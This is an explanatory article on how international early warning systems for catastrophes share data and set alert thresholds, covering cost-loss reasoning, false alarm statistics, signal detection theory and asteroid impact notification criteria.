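# International early warning of catastrophic risks: how data are shared and alert thresholds are set

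## From observation to alert: the parts of a warning system

An early warning system detects a hazard, assesses the danger and alerts people soon enough for them to protect themselves. Most such systems deal with storms, floods and other events that recur every year. A smaller group monitors rarer events that could kill very large numbers of people: asteroid impacts, tsunamis, pandemics, reactor accidents, missile attacks and famines. National agencies, military commands and UN bodies each run part of these systems, often under treaties or standing agreements on what they share and when they must tell one another what they have found. Governments have begun to build similar channels for incidents involving artificial intelligence.

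The UN's definition of an early warning system, quoted in *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* (2025), includes monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment and preparedness as well as the warning itself, such as a siren or phone message. A single village can do all of this. *Alert and Warning Frameworks in the Context of Early Warning Systems* (Villagrán de León, Pruessner and Breedlove, 2013) describes how elders of the Moken people in Thailand saw the sea draw back in December 2004, recognized the sign of a tsunami and ordered everyone to high ground. All but one survived, although the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system at the time. In a modern system, different people carry out each step, often in different countries.

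### The steps of the chain

The first step is observation. A seismometer records a tremor, a laboratory identifies a virus, or a telescope picks up a moving point of light. Some instruments are very simple. *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) describes how Raquel Izarra, in a suburb of Lima, measures the rain twice a day with a homemade gauge and sends the figure to the authorities by WhatsApp. More than 60 other volunteers work with her.

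Institutions then pool their data, because one instrument is seldom enough. A single seismometer cannot locate an earthquake precisely, and a few hours of telescope images leave an asteroid's orbit very uncertain. Pooling also allows *verification*, which means checking against other data or sources that a reported signal is real.

Risk assessment turns the pooled data into an estimate of what may happen, where, when and how badly. The estimate depends on both the physical hazard and exposure, meaning the people and buildings in the way. According to *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems*, up-to-date exposure data are rare, and weather services frequently rely on their forecasters' personal knowledge instead when they issue warnings.

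Two kinds of message can follow, both commonly called warnings. A *notification* tells another institution or state that the sender has found an event or a risk; it need not call for public action. An *alert* declares that its recipients should start some protective action. In the tsunami of July 2025, notifications came first and alerts followed. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, a US agency in Hawaii that serves the countries around the ocean, sent its first threat messages within 10 minutes. These notified governments, and each government decided what to tell people on its own coast. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). Ecuador moved more than 2,300 people out of high-risk areas of the Galápagos hours before waves of about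 1.3 metres arrived.

Institutions need a rule for when to send each kind of message. An *alert threshold* is the probability, measurement or set of criteria at which an institution issues a notification or alert. A *trigger* is a condition that sets off a notification or alert as soon as it is met. The Lima volunteers have a rough threshold. When rain stays at a certain level for three to five days, they expect the ravine above them to give way, so they start warning their neighbours. Where an agency should set its threshold depends on the probability of the harm and the consequences of acting or waiting.

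Many systems use a *graded alert*, which has several levels, each tied to different actions. Before an outdoor concert in Barbados in August 2024, the national weather service issued a thunderstorm watch and later raised it to a warning. The authorities then postponed the concert and evacuated the venue, according to the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025*. An alert level in one system may have no equivalent in another. Villagrán de León and colleagues compared more than 150 alert frameworks and found that the number of levels, the labels and the criteria varied between hazards, and between countries facing the same hazard.

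The earlier parts of a warning system exist to make protective action possible. The time available for that action is the *lead time*, the interval between an alert and the arrival of the harm. A tea farmer in Rwanda who learned that heavy rain was due within 48 hours could reinforce her terraces, clear her water channels and store her dried leaves. Below Peru's glacial lakes, people have 15 to 20 minutes once a debris flow begins. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* estimates that 24 hours' warning cuts damage by 30%, a figure that comes from hazards such as storms and heatwaves. Lead time starts only with the alert, so every minute that institutions spend on pooling, verification and notification shortens it, including the time they spend seeking better evidence.

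The last step is the *all-clear*, a formal message that an earlier notification or alert no longer applies. It matters most when danger comes in pulses. A tsunami, for example, is a series of waves, and the first is often not the largest, so people who return because the sea looks calm may be hit by a later wave.

### Forecasts, decisions and reports

A forecast is separate from a decision to warn, even when one office produces both. A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 10% chance of flooding by Thursday, and later events can show whether forecasts of that kind were well calibrated. The decision to warn also requires a judgement about consequences. At 10%, a farmer may sensibly clear a ditch while a mayor declines to evacuate a city, even though both accept the forecast. Critics of an evacuation order may therefore object either that the probability was wrong or that it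 was too low to justify evacuation. The first problem calls for better forecasts, and the second for a higher evacuation threshold.

Reports of past harm also differ from warnings of future harm, though a single message can be both. When a state announces a reactor accident on its territory, it reports damage at the plant and warns downwind neighbours before the fallout reaches them. An announcement of the first cases of a new disease can also do both. Notification rules need to specify whether they are meant to produce reports or warnings. A rule that takes effect only once someone has confirmed damage will produce reports, some of them useful to others as warnings. A *pre-harm trigger* is a condition that requires notification before anyone has confirmed damage, for instance when a safety system has failed and nobody is hurt. It gives others more time to respond but produces more messages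 about events that come to nothing.

### False alarms, misses and two rates with similar names

A warning system can fail by giving a *false alarm*, which is an alert for a hazard that does not occur, or through a *miss*, which is a harmful event for which it gives no timely alert. Nepal suffered a miss in August 2026, when a glacier collapsed and sent rock, ice and water down a valley, leaving thousands of people dead, injured or missing. Jessop and colleagues report that monsoon flood warning systems were in place, but the torrent swept many people away before they could transmit the data that would have triggered warnings. Phone calls from higher up the valley saved some lives, and one headmaster evacuated 900 pupils without an official alert.

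Whether an alert counts as false depends on the area and period used to score it, and so does any published false-alarm figure. In Barbados, several lightning bolts struck within five kilometres of the concert ground, but the UN's account mentions none at the venue. That alert would count as correct if scored by district and as false if scored by venue.

Two statistics summarise false alarms, and people often mistake one for the other. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of alerts that prove false. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert. The numerator is the same in both, but the first divides by all alerts and the second by all harmless cases:

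- false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct alerts)
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + harmless cases that set off no alert)

The gap between the false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio depends on the *base rate*, which is how often the hazard occurs before anyone takes a new signal into account. Suppose a monitoring centre examines 100,000 signals, 10 of which come from a real threat. It catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly raises an alert on 1% of the harmless signals, which is its false alarm rate. That 1% amounts to about 1,000 false alerts, so about 99% of all its alerts are false, which is its false alarm ratio. If one signal in ten came from a real threat, the same equipment would produce 9,000 correct alerts and 900 false ones, a ratio of about 9%. When a hazard is rare, a detector that hardly ever errs on a harmless signal can therefore still produce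 alerts that are nearly all false. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the ratio in the first case would be about 92%.

### What is different about rare catastrophes

A weather service issues thousands of forecasts a year, so it soon learns whether rain follows on 30% of the days to which it gave a 30% chance. Nobody can check forecasts of a catastrophic asteroid impact or a nuclear attack in this way. Even the base rate is uncertain. Fifty years without an event are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly probability of almost 6%, and also with one in a million. Agencies therefore have to rely on physical models, smaller events of the same type and expert judgement. Smaller events can also mislead the public, because people who have experienced a mild case of a hazard sometimes take it as typical and underestimate a severe one, according to earlier studies cited in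 *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems*.

The harm also crosses borders, so a state's safety can depend on data from instruments it does not own, in countries that may have reasons to withhold the data. In Lima, the people who read the rain gauges live under the ravine, so they have good reason to look carefully and speak up, and they suffer the disruption of their own false alarms. For most catastrophic hazards, the people who detect or report the danger have different interests from those who need the warning. The astronomer who finds an asteroid probably lives nowhere near the place it might strike. A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism for the benefit of people abroad.

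### Who observes, who assesses and who issues the alert

The main international arrangements divide the work as follows.

| Hazard | Observes | Assesses | Notifies other states | Issues the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Survey telescopes, which send their data to the Minor Planet Center | NASA and European Space Agency orbit centres | International Asteroid Warning Network | National governments |
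| Tsunami | National seismic networks, tide gauges, deep-sea buoys | Regional centres such as the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center; national centres | Regional centres | National and local authorities |
| Disease | Clinics, laboratories, national health agencies | The affected state; the World Health Organization (WHO) with outside experts | The affected state, through the WHO | WHO Director-General, to states; health ministries, to the public |
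| Nuclear accident | Plant operators, regulators, radiation monitors | The state where the accident happened; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | That state, directly or through the IAEA | National and local authorities |
| Missile launch | Satellites and radars of individual states, chiefly the United States and Russia | Each state's military command | No global body; some states announce test launches in advance | Military command, to leaders; civil authorities, to the public |
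| Famine | Governments, aid agencies and monitoring services such as the Famine Early Warning Systems Network | Analysts using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a common scale | The same analysts, by publishing their findings | Governments and UN agencies |

International bodies mostly just issue notifications. National and local authorities keep the power to tell people to evacuate, and they are accountable for the consequences. Missile warning is an exception. Rival states share little of their sensor data, and the first alert goes to a few leaders who may have minutes to decide on a response.

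### How many countries have a system

At the national level, the main effort to fill the gaps is Early Warnings for All, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched in March 2022 to cover every person on Earth by 2027. Four agencies each lead one part of the chain: UNDRR leads on risk knowledge, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) on detection and forecasting, the International Telecommunication Union on getting warnings out, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation on preparedness. WMO (2023) describes the scope as weather, climate and related environmental hazards. This excludes missile attacks and asteroid impacts, so the coverage figures are weak evidence of readiness for them.

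In November 2026 the two lead agencies counted 136 countries, 70% of the total, that report having a multi-hazard early warning system, one that covers several kinds of hazard together. WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) reported 119 countries, or 60%, a year earlier. Both totals are based on governments' own reports, and a country can qualify without having all four parts of a warning system. Only 64 of the 136, or about a third of all the world's countries, had capability in all four, according to a draft of the 2026 report that Jessop and colleagues saw. The head of UNDRR thinks the 2027 target is unlikely to be met.

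Countries with substantial or comprehensive warning systems record disaster mortality 6.1 times lower than countries with limited or moderate ones, according to the 2026 report. Warnings can account for only part of that gap. UNDRR noted in 2025 that countries with fuller warning systems also tend to have more advanced strategies for reducing disaster risk in general. They are probably also richer and better built.

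The last steps in a warning system are people receiving the warning and acting on it. Among people polled in 2025 who had lived through a disaster in the previous five years, 80% had received at least one warning, though the share ranged from 95% in East Asia to 47% in Central and Western Africa. Three-quarters of those warned in upper-middle-income countries were able to act on the warning, compared with fewer than half in poorer countries.

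## What an alert threshold is and how it follows from costs and probabilities

Acting on an alert is costly whether or not the hazard arrives, because people lose wages, factories shut and hospitals move patients out. People who ignore an alert suffer losses only if the hazard comes. A well-chosen alert threshold is the probability at which acting and not acting cost the same on average. Meteorologists call this comparison the cost-loss model, which goes back to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the Swedish scientist Anders Ångström.

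### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a port can close before a storm at a cost C. A closed port suffers no further loss, while an open one loses L if the storm strikes. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers all the occasions on which such an event has probability p. Acting costs C every time. Doing nothing costs L on a share p of those occasions and nothing on the rest, an average of p × L. Acting is cheaper when

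p × L > C, or p > C/L.

At a 30% chance of harm, someone should act if acting costs 20% of the potential loss, but not if it costs 40%. That example comes from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which uses the rule to decide when to send an AI system's answer for review. Few studies have measured the ratio of cost to loss in practice. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should therefore respond to a 5% chance of bad weather that a road crew can ignore.

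The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It minimises the average expense over many occasions, but someone whom a single loss would ruin may sensibly pay C at a probability lower than C/L. Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk in this way.

C and L also depend on judgements about what matters. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) weighs deaths and rebuilding against disrupted traffic. Giving more weight to deaths and rebuilding relative to traffic produces earlier warnings, more false alarms and more closures. Two engineers with the same data about a bridge could therefore defend different thresholds.

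### Protection that only partly works

Most protective action leaves some of the loss in place. If acting prevents only a share e of it, acting costs C plus the remaining p × (1 − e) × L, and the rule becomes

p > C/(e × L).

The alert threshold depends on how much loss acting would prevent, which can be far less than the disaster's total loss. For a response that costs 1 against a loss of 100, the threshold is 1% if the response prevents the whole loss, 2% if it prevents half and 10% if it prevents a tenth. If it prevents less than a hundredth, it is not worth taking even when the hazard is certain. Acting on a late alert usually prevents less, so the threshold for the same action rises as lead time runs out.

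Richardson's most general version assigns a separate cost to each combination of action and outcome. Let a be the extra cost of acting when no hazard comes, and b the extra cost of failing to act when one does. Acting has the lower expected cost when the odds of the hazard, p/(1 − p), exceed a/b. The simple rule is the case where a = C and b = L − C.

### From a measurement to a decision

Many detectors supply a measurement, such as a water level, a radar echo or a count of patients with fever, instead of a probability. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for electronic signals in the early 1950s, shows where to set the alert threshold for such a measurement.

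Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the problem with pressure in the eye, a sign of the disease glaucoma. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Any reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as disease will miss some cases and alarm some healthy people. There are four possible results:

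| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real hazards that produce an alert. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. In a breast cancer example from Swets and colleagues, a threshold of 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 cancers and flags 50 healthy women.

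Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve of hits against false alarms. Better instruments or analysis raise the whole curve, allowing more hits for the same number of false alarms. An agency that promises fewer false alarms without better detection is therefore also accepting more misses.

People doing the same job can also work at very different points on the graph. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Some technicians reported cracks in almost none of the sound specimens, while others reported them in nearly all. Swets and colleagues concluded that nobody was controlling the technicians' thresholds. Accuracy also varied widely from base to base, so a common threshold would have solved only part of the problem.

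The best cutoff depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a measurement is when the hazard is present than when it is absent. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the hazard after a measurement equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If s is the base rate, the odds beforehand are s/(1 − s). Acting pays when the resulting odds exceed a/b, so the system should issue an alert when

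likelihood ratio > (1 − s)/s × a/b.

W. Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox derived this result in 1954. The required ratio equals the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. If a hazard is present on 1 day in 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the evidence must be about 10 times as probable on a hazardous day as on a harmless one to justify an alert. If the two errors are equally costly, the required ratio is about 10,000.

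Rarity and high stakes therefore push the cutoff in opposite directions. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of an airport baggage screener. A missed bomb could destroy an aircraft, which favours searching a bag on slight evidence, but almost no bags contain bombs, which favours requiring strong evidence. In experiments, people usually move their cutoff in the right direction when the base rate or the stakes change, but not far enough. This is one reason to set a threshold in advance instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty.

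A threshold that suits one population can also be badly wrong for another. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests that kept the manufacturers' cutoffs for groups with anywhere from 30 to 45,000 infections per 100,000 people. If the costs of errors were the same in every group, the best cutoff, expressed as a likelihood ratio, would have ranged from about 3,000 in the group with the fewest infections to nearly 1 in the group with the most.

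### What a second signal adds

Suppose a hazard is present on 1 day in 10,000, and a detector signals on 99% of those days and on 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million days it produces 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9% are real, because the hazard is so rare. A second signal can do much to offset this low base rate.

Now add a second detector of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first. The results depend on whether an alert requires signals from both detectors or from either one:

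| Condition for an alert | Hazardous days caught, out of 100 | False alarms in a million days | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector signals | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Both detectors signal | 98 | about 1 | 99% |
| Either detector signals | almost 100 | about 2,000 | 5% |

Requiring both signals removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about one more hazard in every 100. This is the statistical case for verification, but it depends heavily on the two detectors' errors being independent. If the second detector also gives a false signal in a tenth of the cases where the first does, perhaps because both use the same faulty software, about 100 false alarms remain and only half the alerts are real. Even a separate confirmatory test may leave considerable doubt. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for HIV screening of company employees, about 0.3% of whom had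 the virus. After positive results on both a screening and a confirmatory test, the probability of infection was still only 13%.

Whether to act on a single signal depends on C/L. The 9% chance justifies a response whose threshold is 1%, but not one whose threshold is 20%. A high false alarm ratio therefore does not prove that a threshold was badly chosen. If a country evacuates whenever the chance of disaster reaches 1%, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, then on average 99 of every 100 evacuations ordered at exactly 1% will be false alarms.

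The same arithmetic can make alerts worthless. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that for increasingly rare events, a system that aims to minimise average loss must issue far fewer warnings than there are events, or it does worse than never acting. The result assumes that the hit rate falls towards zero as events become more extreme, which Stephenson considers typical of forecasts. Where C/L is 1%, a detector that kept a 99% hit rate could issue up to 99 alerts per event without doing worse than never acting.

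Stephenson also compares minimising the average loss with avoiding the worst losses. In his example, a hazard occurs on one day in 30 and C/L is 0.1. The average monthly loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 8%, but the loss in the worst 1% of months is lowest at 23%. A government that cares more about avoiding extreme losses than about keeping the average low can therefore justify more false alarms than the simple rule allows.

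### The argument for very low thresholds

Applied to catastrophes, the cost-loss rule seems to call for action on almost any evidence:

1. Protective action pays when p exceeds C/L.
2. In a catastrophe, L is enormous.
3. C/L is therefore tiny, and governments should act on tiny probabilities.

If a response costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 trillion, the threshold is a probability of 1 in 100,000. This reasoning holds if the cost is modest, the response works, the probability estimate is reliable and the only choice is to act now or never, but any of these conditions can fail.

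The claim about L is plausible but does not hold for every hazard. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) hypothesizes that extreme events usually cost much more than preventive action, which would make C/L low. Stephenson points out that more extreme weather generally affects a smaller area, so C/L can rise or fall as severity increases. That objection is weaker for a pandemic, which can spread across the world, but L must still include only the loss that a particular response would prevent. If a border closure delays an epidemic by a week, for example, L is the loss that people can prevent by using that extra week.

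### When the response does harm

Evacuations can kill frail patients, and travel bans can hold up medical supplies. These harms belong in C. Some responses could also cause a disaster of their own. Suppose the response has a chance q of causing a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent. Acting then pays only when

p > C/(e × L) + q/e.

As L grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second does not change. If q is 1 in 10,000, no loss is large enough to justify acting on a probability below 1 in 10,000. The argument for very low thresholds leaves out the chance that acting causes the catastrophe. It is weakest for military retaliation, where responding to a false alarm could start the war that the warning system exists to prevent.

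False alarms also take up inspectors' time and shelter space and wear down public patience, so C can rise with the number of alerts. When inspectors search aircraft wings for cracks, weighing lives against dollars favours a low threshold. But Swets and colleagues warn that, because cracks are so rare, even moderate or strict thresholds tend to ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

### When the estimate may be wrong

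A very small probability usually comes from a model or a chain of reasoning, and the chance of a mistake in that reasoning may be far larger than the probability itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem in one equation. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

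A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the report puts that probability at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

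A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny given to the best ones. They also discuss a physics paper in which the estimated chance of a particle collider in New York State producing dangerous "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would mean about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. Survival alone was weak evidence of safety, because observers could exist only on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger danger, but nobody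 could have known that beforehand.

Some published figures are far smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> at a conference on catastrophic risks. No human argument is reliable enough to justify taking a number that small at face value.

Allowing for model error tends to raise very small probability estimates, which strengthens the case for concern. But most of the revised figure then depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind the original estimate is flawed, and Ord and colleagues concede that there is very little basis for estimating that chance for the Large Hadron Collider. An agency with a threshold of one in a million would often be acting on a guess about its own errors. At a threshold such as the 1% used for asteroid notifications, an added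 chance of one in a million makes no practical difference.

Checking a tiny, doubtful probability is often a better response. If a second, independent argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

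One objection is that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it doesn't settle hard cases where someone has proposed a mechanism and nobody can say how likely it is.

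The equation also applies to estimates near certainty, which become lower once we account for possible errors. If a computer shows a 99.99% chance of an attack, the real chance may be much lower because the computer may be faulty.

### The value of waiting

The cost-loss rule compares acting now with never acting, but officials can often wait for the next forecast. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) therefore treats hurricane preparation as a series of decisions in which officials account for the better forecasts they will get if they wait.

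Suppose an evacuation costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, so the threshold is 5%. If the chance of a hurricane strike is 10%, people should leave now under the simple rule. But suppose tomorrow's forecast will show for certain whether the hurricane will strike, and an evacuation tomorrow would still prevent 80% of the loss. Evacuating now costs 1. Waiting costs nothing if the hurricane turns away and 5 if it strikes (1 for the evacuation and 4 in losses that come too late to prevent), so the average cost is 10% of 5, or 0.5. Waiting is better even though the probability is twice the threshold. If an evacuation tomorrow would prevent only 40% of the loss, the average cost of waiting rises to 1.3 and people should leave now.

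Waiting helps most when new data will arrive soon, could change the decision and will leave enough time to act, and it helps little when the evidence will stay ambiguous until the harm begins. Later forecasts are usually more accurate, so officials who can respond faster can wait longer and issue fewer false alarms. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, measured this effect using US hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018, for decisions made 48 to 72 hours ahead. In some regions, each six-hour cut in the lead time officials needed could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Better roads and rehearsed plans can shorten that lead time, and so reduce false alarms even if the forecasts stay the same.

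### Several thresholds instead of one

Drastic action on a tiny probability can be a mistake because the response may do harm, the estimate may be unreliable, and waiting may bring better information. These objections are much weaker for a phone call, an extra satellite pass or a check of emergency supplies, which cost little and which officials can cancel if the signal fades. Graded alerts can therefore set a lower threshold for cheap, reversible actions than for expensive ones.

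*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) assigns hypothetical costs to the four colours that Britain's Met Office uses for severe weather warnings. The table uses the paper's figures for a typical member of the public and reduces the weather to either heavy rain or very little. The thresholds come from applying the cost-loss rule one level at a time, so the warning moves up a level when the probability of heavy rain exceeds the extra cost of the higher level divided by the extra damage it prevents.

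| Level | Cost of protection | Damage if heavy rain comes | Probability at which this level becomes best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 100 | |
| Yellow | 4 | 48 | 8% |
| Amber | 12 | 22 | 31% |
| Red | 25 | 0 | 59% |

With only green and red levels, the threshold would be a 25% chance of heavy rain. Adding the two middle levels lowers the threshold for the first protective step to 8% and raises the threshold for the full response to 59%. At a 20% chance of heavy rain, a two-level system would trigger no action, and the average cost would be 20. A yellow alert would reduce it to 13.6.

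Having several alert levels helps only if the lower ones change what people do, because an alert that nobody acts on still has a cost. The best early steps also shorten the time needed for later ones. For example, if a hospital locates ambulances before it is ordered to evacuate, officials can wait longer before making the expensive decision to evacuate. If frequent low-level alerts make people less likely to respond to a serious one, that loss should be counted as part of their cost. By the same reasoning, a notification between governments should usually have a lower threshold than a public alert, provided it remains inexpensive and does not provoke a costly reaction.

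The choice of warning level also depends on whose losses count. Economou and colleagues drew up a second table of losses, for a forecaster whose reputation suffers after a false alarm, and used rainfall data from Devon to work out the best warnings under each table. A red warning was best for the member of the public in the three highest categories of forecast rain, but it was never best for the forecaster. The Met Office's automated tool, which had no explicit table of losses, gave results closer to the forecaster's, suggesting one red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

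## Thresholds set as a probability: asteroid impact warnings

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies the United Nations when the chance of an asteroid hitting Earth exceeds 1%. Few warning bodies can state a threshold so simply. IAWN can because gravity determines almost all of an asteroid's motion, so astronomers can calculate where it will be years from now and how uncertain that calculation is. IAWN first used the threshold for a real asteroid in January 2025.

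### From telescopes to governments

Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night, and software picks out points of light that have moved against the stars. Observers send the positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, the world's clearing house for such measurements. It received more than 44 million in 2024, according to steering committee minutes from IAWN (2025). The center lists possible discoveries on a public web page so that other observatories can measure them.

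Three groups compute orbits from the pooled data: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies in California, the European Space Agency's (ESA's) Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre in Italy, and NEODyS, a privately owned Italian service. Because observations never fix an orbit exactly, each group works out the range of orbits that fit the data and gives more weight to those that fit better. The impact probability is the weighted share of these orbits that end in a collision.

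Two bodies, both set up in 2014 on UN recommendations, deal with the results. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links the institutions that find, track and assess asteroids. By February 2025 it had 61 signatories in 28 countries. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies and advises on missions to study or deflect an asteroid. When IAWN finds a credible threat, it tells SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informs member states. Governments decide whether to evacuate people or launch a mission.

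Before IAWN notifies anyone, the three centres compare their results. They were already doing this for 2024 YR4, the asteroid that prompted the 2025 notification, when its impact probability was about 0.5%. They looked at how each centre weighted particular observations, which ones it had rejected as outliers, and whether any had timing errors. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), IAWN began to prepare the notification only once all three agreed that the probability had passed 1%.

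This agreement among the three centres protects against faulty software and poor assumptions, but much less against bad observations, because all three use the same observations. IAWN therefore prefers to have two or three telescopes tracking an important object, so that an error at one does not go unnoticed. Astronomers also used better software to remeasure some of the earliest images of 2024 YR4, in which the fast-moving asteroid had left a streak.

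### Three thresholds

IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report* (2017) sets out the thresholds, each with its own conditions:

| Action | Probability of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a notification | above 1% | above 10 metres | no limit |
| Governments start planning on the ground | above 10% | above 20 metres | within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | above 1% | above 50 metres | within 50 years |

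Planning on the ground has a higher probability threshold than planning a space mission because it can start later. A space mission takes years to build and fly, and an evacuation takes much less time. Local planners also need to know roughly where the asteroid might hit. Early on, the possible impact points form a *risk corridor* that can stretch across several continents. The corridor shortens as astronomers determine the orbit more precisely.

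Astronomers rarely know an asteroid's size at first, because a small, shiny rock can look as bright as a large, dark one. The criteria therefore let them use *absolute magnitude* instead, which is the brightness an object would have at a standard distance, with lower numbers for brighter objects. A magnitude of 28 stands for 10 metres, 27 for 20 metres and 26 for 50 metres. The 50-metre figure assumes a very dark surface, so SMPAG is more likely to consider an object whose true size is in doubt.

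### How the bodies chose the numbers

IAWN's early slides, *SMPAG Task 5.1 Criteria and Thresholds*, set no minimum probability for notification. IAWN would have warned of any possible impact by an object larger than 10 metres, however unlikely. The 1% threshold appears in another version of the slides, published by SMPAG, which accepted the criteria in February 2017.

IAWN and SMPAG called 1% "a compromise between not being overly alarmist and not warning too late". They also said that individuals and governments can understand it and that issuing such a warning shows the network is working. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* adds that the thresholds should be simple. The 20-metre limit for planning on the ground was a response to the asteroid of about 18 metres that exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about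 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass.

Neither body published a cost calculation for these thresholds. Under the cost-loss rule, 1% is the right threshold for a response that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent. Sending a message and booking telescopes cost far less than that when a city may be at risk, so the rule alone would give a lower threshold. The choice of 1% makes more sense if the main harm from a warning is public alarm and lost credibility.

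The United States has a partial cost test for launching a mission to prevent an impact, which is a much more expensive step. The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) recommends considering a mission when the probability of impact is above 10% and the impact is less than 50 years away. The mission must be feasible and much more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it, and waiting for better data must substantially reduce its chance of success. The impact must also be likely either to kill around 100 or more people in the United States whom evacuation could not save, or to cost the country more than the mission would. The report estimates that a mission would cost $400 million to $800 million, so Chelyabinsk, with about $33 million in damage, would have failed the test.

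This test compares the mission's cost with the damage if the asteroid hits, without multiplying that damage by the probability of impact. An $800 million mission that could prevent $1 billion of damage at a 10% chance of impact would pass the American test, although the expected loss is only $100 million. Under the cost-loss rule, the damage would have to exceed $8 billion. The difference matters little for a direct hit on a large city but could matter a great deal for a remote area. The test also includes only American losses. When the danger is outside the United States, the council recommends consulting other countries and sets no benchmark.

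### The Torino and Palermo scales

The Torino scale is one of two that astronomers use to describe how serious a possible impact is. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised it for the public. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of impact with its energy. Level 0 means no hazard worth attention, and level 1 is a routine discovery that poses no unusual danger. Levels 2 to 4 call for attention from astronomers, and an object reaches level 3 when it has at least a 1% chance of an impact that could cause local destruction. Levels 5 to 7 are threatening, and levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen, in order of increasing severity.

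The Palermo scale is for specialists. It compares the probability of one impact with the *background risk*, the chance that any object of at least the same energy will hit Earth before the same date:

P = log<sub>10</sub>(p ÷ (f × T)), where f = 0.03 × E<sup>−0.8</sup>.

Here p is the impact probability, T the years until the impact, E its energy in megatons of TNT, and f the expected number of such impacts per year. A value of 0 means the risk equals the background risk, −2 means it is a hundredth of the background risk, and +1 means it is ten times the background risk.

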